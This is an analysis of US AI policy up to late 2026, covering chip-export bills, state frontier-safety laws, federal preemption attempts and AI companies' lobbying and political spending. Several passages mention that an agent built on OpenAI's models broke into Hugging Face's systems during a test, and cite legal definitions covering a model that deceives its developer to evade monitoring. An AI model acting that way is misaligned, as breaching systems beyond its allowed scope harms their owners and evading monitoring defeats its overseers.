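| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Introduced in September 2025 | Compulsory testing, which the administration has avoided |
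| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Draft only; became the FRONTIER Act | Safety groups, over preemption |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Introduced in July 2026 with 11 cosponsors by November; under revision | Whether stricter state laws survive |

### Did the defence bill make the difference?

The defence bill (NDAA) has passed every year for about half a century, so a measure included in it can become law without a separate vote. Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through this bill. Chip controls fit into a national security bill more easily than mandatory audits of American AI companies, though supporters of audits could cite the risks of biological weapons and cyberattacks.

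But a place in the defence bill doesn't guarantee that a measure will become law. In 2025, negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act and left out a Trump-backed proposal to preempt state AI laws. Congress can also pass a standalone bill when enough members want it. On 3 December, the day Scott cleared the chip bills, Trump signed a bipartisan law to speed up permits for energy projects and infrastructure, with rules on data centres' electricity costs, as AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reported. The Senate had voted 73 to 25 in November to advance what appears to be the same bill, which senators had introduced only in September.

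The division of work between committees probably helped the chip bills too. Export controls belong to House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. Mast chaired House Foreign Affairs and had written one of the bills, and in Senate Banking, Scott's consent was enough. Authority over frontier AI is more scattered. One bill would give powers to the Department of Energy, another to Commerce and a third to Homeland Security. Some incoming Democratic chairs were already lobbying against a single House panel on AI, to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. Congress can overcome this problem, as it did with the permitting law, which touched environmental reviews, nuclear licensing and the courts.

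Some members of Congress were willing to regulate both chip exports and frontier AI, so the two sets of bills do not come from opposing camps. Obernolte cosponsors the AI Overwatch Act, and so does Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who also sponsors a bill on shutting down dangerous AI systems, according to BillTrack50's list.

### The price of a federal rule

The dispute over state law is the best explanation for the FRONTIER Act's slow progress. States do not license chip exports, so lawmakers could agree on the chip bills without settling that dispute, but any serious federal rule for developers raises it immediately.

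Preemption of state AI laws is also hard to compromise on. Relief from those laws is the main reason many companies would support a federal bill. Safety groups and many Democrats refuse to trade state laws already in force for federal duties that might be weaker. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, so there is little support for preemption without federal rules to replace the state ones. Trahan's revision meets the Democrats' objection but may lead the Republican who wrote the bill with her to withdraw support.

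Preemption does not fully explain why these bills stalled. The Risk Evaluation Act did not offer companies preemption in exchange for its testing programme, and it also stalled. The administration's preference for voluntary testing probably hurt that bill more.

Lobbying explains little of the difference, because some of the heaviest lobbying was against the chip bills. Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a hearing that the company had spent $5 million fighting the GAIN AI Act. A few days before Mast's committee voted in January, about a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks on his bill, two of them with the same typing error. Nobody has shown who paid for the campaign, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to it. The committee still approved the bill by a wide margin. But lobbying delayed new controls by a year, and it worked best when the White House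 supported Nvidia. Some AI developers also wanted tighter chip controls, since they compete with the Chinese companies that would use the chips.

### The Megaspeed affair

Officials were already investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, had let chips reach China. On 29 October 2026, the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with her but said he had not believed she was an agent. Megaspeed says it follows the law, and the Chinese government calls the spying allegations unfounded.

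Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. Members of both parties used the episode to demand passage of the three chip bills. Banks and Warren cited it in a joint statement, as did the Republican senator Pete Ricketts in support of the MATCH Act. Lawmakers also asked why the Commerce Department had not acted against Megaspeed sooner, which strengthened the argument for letting Congress review the department's decisions.

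The White House, which had helped defeat the GAIN AI Act, had stopped simply resisting chip-export bills, though it did not endorse them. Mast said it had added language to the AI Overwatch Act on Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

The bills had got that far before the affair. Mast's committee had voted nine months earlier, and Banks had secured a place for his bill in the Senate's defence bill by July. The affair probably helped most in the final negotiations, where the GAIN AI Act had failed. The election also mattered, and Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* credits both events with giving the bills new momentum. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, promised to work for the bills.

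Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most expensive systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day.

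The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If operators offer a system to others, it must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, slightly below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million will buy more operations, so the bill's threshold will rise relative to one set in operations.

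The bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach. It excludes both incidents during structured tests and systems that a company has not offered to outsiders, and the breach began in a test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee.

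So a scandal alone was not enough. In November, supporters of chip controls had bills that a committee or the Senate's defence negotiators had already worked on, and they could ask their colleagues to keep them in. In July, supporters of a shutdown power had to start with a new bill.

### What the new majority has promised

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They take control on 3 January 2027. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress.

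What Democrats will do with their majorities is still a matter of promises. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has said they will investigate both Nvidia and the administration over chip sales. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and other accounts list plans for laws as well:

- Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair in November, is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would leave stricter state laws in place.
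- Senator Mark Warner has proposed a process, led by the standards agency NIST, to test and verify AI models.
- Senator Maria Cantwell wants developers to report incidents promptly, including a loss of control over AI agents.
- Representative Ro Khanna plans to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most far-reaching bill, which would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates an agency to oversee it. Like any other bill, it will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends, and they would have to reintroduce it.

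Democrats can pass a bill in the House by themselves. In the Senate they need 60 votes to end debate on most bills, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House even if every Democrat voted to override. This is why Trahan's choice about Obernolte matters. She can probably get her revised bill through the House without him, but she would then have a harder time finding Republican votes in the Senate or persuading Trump to sign it.

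## State laws on frontier developers and federal attempts to override them

While Congress has argued over preemption, three states have passed safety laws for frontier developers. California's has applied since January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's phases in during 2027 and 2028. American developers therefore have binding duties at home, but under state law. The Trump administration has spent much of the same period trying to stop states from regulating AI.

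### What the three laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, in September 2025. It covers anyone who trains, or starts training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. As in the later Great American AI Act draft, catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

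California's SB 53 requires the company to explain in its plan how it tests for dangerous abilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects model weights, and how it handles the risks of models it uses internally. The law does not set a standard for how good the plan must be, but a company that violates its own plan is breaking the law. In this respect, SB 53 is much stronger than the White House Accord.

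Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. About every three months, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. All frontier developers must let employees who work on these risks report serious dangers without retaliation.

New York and Illinois copied much of this text, but they set shorter deadlines and higher penalties.

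| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone may soon die or suffer serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
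| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's law was originally tougher. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

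New York added a registration requirement. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement naming its owners and contacts. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will collect the statements, charge developers for its costs, and write further reporting rules if it thinks they would help. The statement does not cover the model's safety, so the requirement only slightly resembles a licence.

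Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making his state the first to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer and prohibits the developer from making payment depend on the result. Auditors see unredacted documents, while the state and the public get a redacted report. The audit mainly tests whether a company has followed the law and its own plan, so a company with a vague plan might pass easily.

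### How the 10^26 threshold survived

California legislators used the threshold from Biden's order in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York legislators included it in the first version of the RAISE Act, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes. They passed that version in June 2025, five months after Trump revoked the order. SB 53 and SB 315 later used the same threshold.

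The states require a developer to add the compute it uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to that of the original run. Suppose a company stops a run on 50,000 H100s after 52 days, at 9 × 10^25 operations, to stay below the threshold. Another 12 days of reinforcement learning on the same chips at the same efficiency would add about 2 × 10^25 operations, and the laws would then cover the model.

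But the states left out Biden's lower threshold for biological models and his reporting duty for large computing clusters, so a small model that helps design pathogens falls outside their laws. California expects the main threshold to go out of date, so its Department of Technology must recommend any changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

### What the states cannot see or stop

BIS's 2024 proposal would have required companies to report planned training runs, but none of the three state laws requires this. A state may learn about a model only when the company releases it, assesses the risks of using it internally, or has an incident.

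The laws also do not let officials refuse permission for a release. The attorney general can sue afterwards, but a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, or if the thieves use the model to cause a catastrophe, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a frontier model without triggering a report. Loss of control also has to cause death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI probably would not have had to report the Hugging Face breach under this definition.

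States also have no general right to see the National Security Agency's classified benchmark or intelligence about who is trying to steal model weights, and developers can redact their published documents to protect national security. Even a well-funded state regulator would therefore have trouble judging some of the most serious risks.

### From the moratorium to the executive order

The first federal attempt to stop state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. Senate rules require such bills to concern spending and revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz and his allies tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025), states that regulated AI heavily would have lost access to a new $500 million fund. Democrats argued that the Commerce Department could also have taken back some of the $42.45 billion already in the broadband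 programme. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

In November, Trump asked Congress to put preemption in the defence bill, warning that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race". That failed too. On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which gave several agencies the job of opposing state laws, as Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe:

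- The Justice Department would create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" laws within 90 days and make the states that had them ineligible for some broadband money.
- Other agencies would consider withholding discretionary grants.
- The Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission would look for ways to override state laws with federal rules.

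Congress can preempt state laws, but the president cannot do so alone. The task force therefore has to persuade courts to strike down state laws for violating the Constitution or conflicting with federal law.

### What the task force has done

Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force in a January 2026 memo saying that AI companies should "be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The task force could argue that a state law was unconstitutional, unlawfully regulated interstate commerce, or conflicted with existing federal rules.

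The Justice Department first joined a case against a state AI law on 24 April, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). xAI had sued Colorado over a law meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in areas such as hiring and lending. The department objected that the law compelled and authorised discrimination, partly because it exempted systems that aimed to increase diversity (National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026)). The dispute did not concern catastrophic risk. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's press statement did not mention the task force.

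Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled. The department does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier laws by December 2026.

The other agencies were also slow. Commerce's list was still overdue in May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law impliedly preempts conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

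Trump's order had also directed his advisers to draft a national law. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a four-page legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its recommendations imposed no duties and preempted no state laws. The White House wanted existing agencies to oversee AI and opposed state laws that regulate how companies develop models.

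### The letter to Utah

The administration had more success in Utah, where it needed to persuade only Republican legislators. Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google sales manager, had introduced HB 286, which used the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have let whistleblowers sue. It would also have required companies with popular chatbots to have a plan to protect children.

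In a letter on 12 February 2026, the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state AI bill and considered the bill "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. The letter was probably a large part of the reason, though legislators may have had other objections.

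The White House's opposition to the Utah bill is hard to reconcile with the executive order, which said that federal legislation should not override state child-safety laws. The White House could have asked Utah to keep the child-protection plan and drop the rest, but it rejected the whole bill.

### One standard or none

The case for a national standard is reasonable in principle. A frontier model is the same product in every state, and a catastrophe would not stop at a state border. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the group estimates preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends heavily on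 CCIA's own assumptions. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, also argues that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most.

These arguments are much weaker against the frontier laws. Most of the state bills concerned other matters, such as deepfakes and undisclosed chatbots. Small businesses do not train models with 10^26 operations, and the heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as so similar that they form a de facto national standard. Where they differ, a company can usually comply with all three by following the strictest. For example, reporting every incident within 72 hours also meets California's deadline.

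All three state laws let officials accept federal incident reporting in place of the state's own system if the federal standards are at least roughly as strict. Congress or a federal agency could therefore remove most of the duplication in incident reporting without preempting state law.

Adam Thierer, of the centre-right R Street Institute, summed up the main objection to the moratorium as "you can't preempt something with nothing", in Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026). The law more or less allows Congress to do this. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* gives the example of airlines, which Congress deregulated while barring states from regulating prices, routes and services. But Congress kept strict federal safety rules for aircraft, whereas the moratorium would have blocked state safety rules for AI without replacing them with federal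 ones.

Many state officials would welcome a federal law. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). Preemption would be much easier to defend if it came with federal duties at least as strong as the state ones.

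### Does the opposition reveal federal priorities?

The lack of a federal law is weak evidence of what officials want, because Congress often fails to pass bills that many members support. The White House's opposition to Utah's HB 286 is stronger evidence because it was a choice. The White House could have left Utah alone without new powers or 60 Senate votes, and the bill would have cost the federal government nothing.

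The administration's March framework proposed a light federal standard and justified preemption mostly on the grounds of innovation and competition with China. This makes it less likely that the administration opposed state laws because it feared they would get in the way of strong federal rules. The Utah letter therefore seems to be better evidence of its priorities than Congress's inaction is. The letter suggests that in early 2026 the administration cared more about sparing developers new duties than about learning what risks they had found.

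A single letter is limited evidence, though, and this one came before Anthropic released Mythos and the White House began to take frontier testing more seriously. The only state law that the Justice Department is known to have challenged in court was about discrimination, and California has enforced its frontier law since January without a federal lawsuit.

The administration may soon face the same choice again. Fiefia unseated a state senator in the June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session. If it passes, Utah will be the first Republican-led state with a safety law for frontier developers.

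## What AI developers and chipmakers asked for

AI companies' requests only partly fit a common explanation for the gap between strict chip controls abroad and light oversight at home. The explanation is that frontier developers lobbied for chip controls, which hold back Chinese rivals, and against domestic rules, which would bind the developers themselves. This fairly describes what OpenAI wanted in March 2025, but it never described Anthropic well, and Nvidia has fought the chip controls. By September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for binding federal rules.

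| Company | Outward controls | Domestic rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2025: keep the Diffusion Rule's tiers, but put more countries in the top one | August 2024: against SB 1047. March 2025: voluntary testing and preemption. June 2026: compulsory testing and preemption. September 2026: mandatory national rules, with more state laws until then |
| Anthropic | March 2025: tighter controls, including on the H20 | August 2024: cautiously favourable to SB 1047. September 2025: for SB 53. June 2026: a federal power to block or deter dangerous releases |
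| Google | March 2025: "balanced" controls that burden American cloud companies less | 2024: against SB 1047. March 2025: preemption. May 2026: agreed to voluntary testing |
| Meta | July 2024: against closing models to keep them from China; it has said much less about chips | 2024: against SB 1047. September 2025: set up a political committee to oppose state AI rules |
| Microsoft | February 2025: drop the Diffusion Rule's caps on Tier 2. November 2025: for the GAIN AI Act | May 2023: licences for the most capable models. May 2026: agreed to voluntary testing |
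| Nvidia | January 2025: against the Diffusion Rule. Late 2025: against the GAIN AI Act | December 2025: one federal standard in place of state rules |

### SB 1047 in 2024

California's SB 1047, which Scott Wiener introduced in the state senate in February 2024, was the first serious attempt to put safety duties on frontier developers. It covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A run of about 10^26 operations on H100s costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. At less than about $1.44 per chip-hour, the same run would cost less than $100 million and the bill would not cover it.

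The bill would have required a developer to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have banned the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. None of the three current state laws includes such a ban. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer, American or foreign, buying enough compute to train a covered model.

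OpenAI opposed the bill in an August 2024 letter to Wiener, arguing that the federal government should handle national security risks from AI and that a state law could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic first asked for changes, including less enforcement before any harm had occurred. After Wiener accepted many of them, Dario Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, said California should probably pass it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

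The developers were already split in 2024. OpenAI's argument for federal rules matched its earlier position. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the Senate in May 2023 to license the most capable models.

### The March 2025 submissions

Seven months after its letter to Wiener, OpenAI answered the White House's request for advice on its AI Action Plan. It asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government, with relief from state laws for companies that joined. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

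OpenAI was much keener on rules for other countries. It wanted to keep the Diffusion Rule's three tiers, with more countries in the top tier and China shut out. It also wanted to discourage the use of Chinese chips and some Chinese models.

Anthropic asked for stricter chip controls than Biden's. It wanted to restrict the H20, which the administration did the following month, and to lower the number of chips a Tier 2 buyer could receive without a licence. At home, it wanted the government to build up its capacity to test models for national security risks. Google asked for preemption and complained that the Diffusion Rule burdened American cloud companies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had made a similar complaint in February and urged the administration to drop the caps on Tier 2 countries.

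### Anthropic and OpenAI on SB 53

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The law's duties fall on Anthropic itself.

OpenAI's position was less clear. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. A year later, Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. This is a generous account of what the company did before the bill passed.

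### The two proposals of June 2026

OpenAI changed its position on federal testing in early June 2026, within about a day of Trump's order on voluntary testing. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal law based on the three state laws. The law would have required safety plans, yearly independent audits, incident reports, protection of model weights, and CAISI testing of the most capable models before release. The blueprint also called for maintaining America's advantage in compute, as the blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

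Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reads the text clause by clause and finds that the test would be mandatory, but CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would still decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan compares this to a well-funded government red team with a duty to publish. On CAISI's small budget, some models might well have been released untested.

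OpenAI also wanted Congress to override state laws on the same risks once the federal framework was in place. Khan's main worry is that preemption could come first, leaving developers without a working state or federal law for years. Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but there are no agreed methods yet for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic (2026) published its own framework about a week later. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic differed from OpenAI on the two points that matter most here:

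- **Stopping a release.** Anthropic wanted some way to block or deter dangerous models. It offered several options, including fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed a violation, and limits on models already in use. An agency might have to go to court first.
- **State laws.** Congress should leave them alone unless it passed a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. Even then, it should override only state rules on the functions it had taken over.

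Companies that support "a national standard" can mean very different things by it. OpenAI's March 2025 proposal would have replaced state duties with a voluntary scheme. Its June 2026 proposal would have kept roughly the duties the states had already written and added a test. Anthropic's proposal could have stopped a company from releasing a model. In December 2025, Jensen Huang told reporters that state-by-state rules would bring the industry to a halt. He was asking for preemption, but he didn't say what a federal law should require.

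### OpenAI's call for binding rules in September

In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) was still urging states to stick to a common core of safety plans, incident reports and audits. It warned that extra provisions would create a patchwork of state rules and take resources away from safety, especially at small companies.

On 9 September OpenAI's Lehane asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned, and wanted states to keep setting stricter standards until it did. OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, chatbots used by children, and screening of DNA orders. Lehane acknowledged that the company had not previously backed some of them and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. He also wanted developers to notify any organisation whose systems their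 models had broken into. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July.

This was a real change, though Lehane mostly referred to the June blueprint for the content of a federal law. He wrote that governments should set shared standards for when to slow or stop development, but he did not propose an agency with the power to enforce them.

### Lobbying

Lobbying disclosures show which subjects a company raised and roughly what it spent, but usually not which side it took. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* lists some of the subjects for July to September 2026. Anthropic lobbied on the export controls in the AI Overwatch Act. OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity tests for frontier models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Nvidia lobbied on export controls, competition policy and responsible AI design.

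Nvidia spent $2.15 million on lobbying in the quarter, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to filings cited in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures total $5.8 million, but *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, gives about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to the companies' accounting methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

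Anthropic also outspent OpenAI on lobbying in the first half of the year, $3.53 million to $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. So heavy lobbying by a developer does not by itself show that it opposes regulation.

Nvidia's lobbying spending rose most sharply, from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, the year it fought the GAIN AI Act. Senator Banks claimed that the company spent $5 million against his bill. That would be most of the 2025 total, so he may have included lobbying on other subjects. Huang had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he said that the best chips should go to American companies, and Eastland reports that Huang did not recall the earlier remark.

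### Election money on both sides

The industry's election money went mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, among others. It supports faster deployment and opposes rules that differ from state to state. A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit tied to it, and Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions on the condition that the money not be spent on elections.

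The head of one safety group told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The spending on congressional races does not bear this out. CNBC's figures up to 20 October, as relayed in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, are roughly:

| | Primaries | General election | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's network | $26 million | $8 million | $34 million |
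| Groups that want stronger safeguards | $32.1 million | $6.9 million | $39 million |

These totals leave out races for state office, where Meta's committees have concentrated, and money the groups had received but not spent. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-linked political groups on both sides.

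The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.3 million against him, and a committee in the Public First network spent about $15 million for him. He lost with 35 per cent of the vote to the winner's 39.

OpenAI's role in Leading the Future is disputed. OpenAI says in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it has given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and that Brockman supports the group in a personal capacity. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Lehane was among those who advised on setting it up, and Campaign Legal Center names OpenAI among the donors. Both accounts may be true, because the centre also counts nonprofits that hide their donors, and OpenAI's statement did not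 mention gifts to those.

Some OpenAI employees wanted stricter regulation than Leading the Future, a super PAC that the company's president, Brockman, had funded, was seeking. According to newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική*, Brockman and his wife had planned to give the group a second $25 million but cancelled the gift after OpenAI employees criticised them.

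By the autumn both networks had become cautious. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November. It was a bad year for Republicans generally, so the losses are weak evidence of how voters saw the money.

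### How much does self-interest explain?

Self-interest explains the positions on chips well. An American developer loses almost nothing when Nvidia cannot sell to Alibaba, and it gains because a Chinese competitor has to train on fewer or worse chips. It may also get chips sooner under a law like the GAIN AI Act, which Microsoft, one of the largest American chip buyers, supported.

American companies are less supportive of controls that affect places where they want to build. Microsoft and Google objected to the Diffusion Rule, which limited their data centres abroad. Hindustan Times notes that the chip bills of 2026 could also hurt Microsoft and OpenAI, which are trying to build overseas. Nvidia earns money from every chip it exports, so it has an interest in looser controls. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on Tier 2 countries, but it had little to lose from them in 2025 because it mostly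 rented its computing power from American cloud companies.

The explanation fits domestic policy less well, because Anthropic asked for rules that would let the government stop its releases. A developer that cared only about cost would have opposed every new duty or asked only for preemption. Days after Anthropic made its request, the Commerce Department's export order led it to switch off two of its models, but it kept its position. In September, Amodei went further and argued for pacing frontier development across the industry.

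Sceptics reply that strict rules favour large incumbents. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI's call for compulsory testing reflected business interests as well as real concern about safety. Big companies can pay for the tests, while cheap Chinese open models might face severe restrictions or lose access to the American market. Khan says the audits and tests could be a "tollbooth" for start-ups that reach the frontier, depending on who pays and on the threshold, which OpenAI left undefined.

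Anthropic defined its thresholds, and they weaken this objection. A training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, which many start-ups could afford. But a start-up would have no duties until it also had $500 million in AI revenue or a $1 billion research budget, and by then it could pay an evaluator. The objection is stronger for Chinese developers of open models, who cannot monitor or withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Lehane denies wanting this result and says frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name".

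Self-interest explains OpenAI's June blueprint fairly well, because OpenAI already faced or expected similar duties under the three state laws. A single federal law would have cost it little extra, and the one big addition, the CAISI test, could not have stopped a release. Its September position is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI endorsed more state bills without getting preemption in return. OpenAI did have a reputation to repair after the Hugging Face breach, and a company risks little by asking for a law that Congress may never pass. Anthropic also benefits commercially from a reputation for safety, but of the six companies' records, its record is the hardest to explain as an attempt to avoid costs.

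### Did the government do what companies wanted?

Nvidia got most of what it wanted on exports in 2025. The administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, which Nvidia, Microsoft and Google had criticised, and helped defeat the GAIN AI Act. It then allowed H200 sales that Amodei compared to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. But officials also blocked H20 sales for three months. By late 2026, BIS was tightening its rules again, and Congress was close to passing three chip bills that Nvidia or its trade association had resisted. Export policy therefore closely matched Nvidia's preferences only while the White House shared them.

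At home, the government often asked less of AI developers than the leading ones were willing to accept. In 2024, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic objected to mandatory reporting of large training runs, but Trump revoked the executive order it was based on on the first day of his second term. OpenAI asked for mandatory testing in June 2026, but the framework the administration finished two months later was voluntary.

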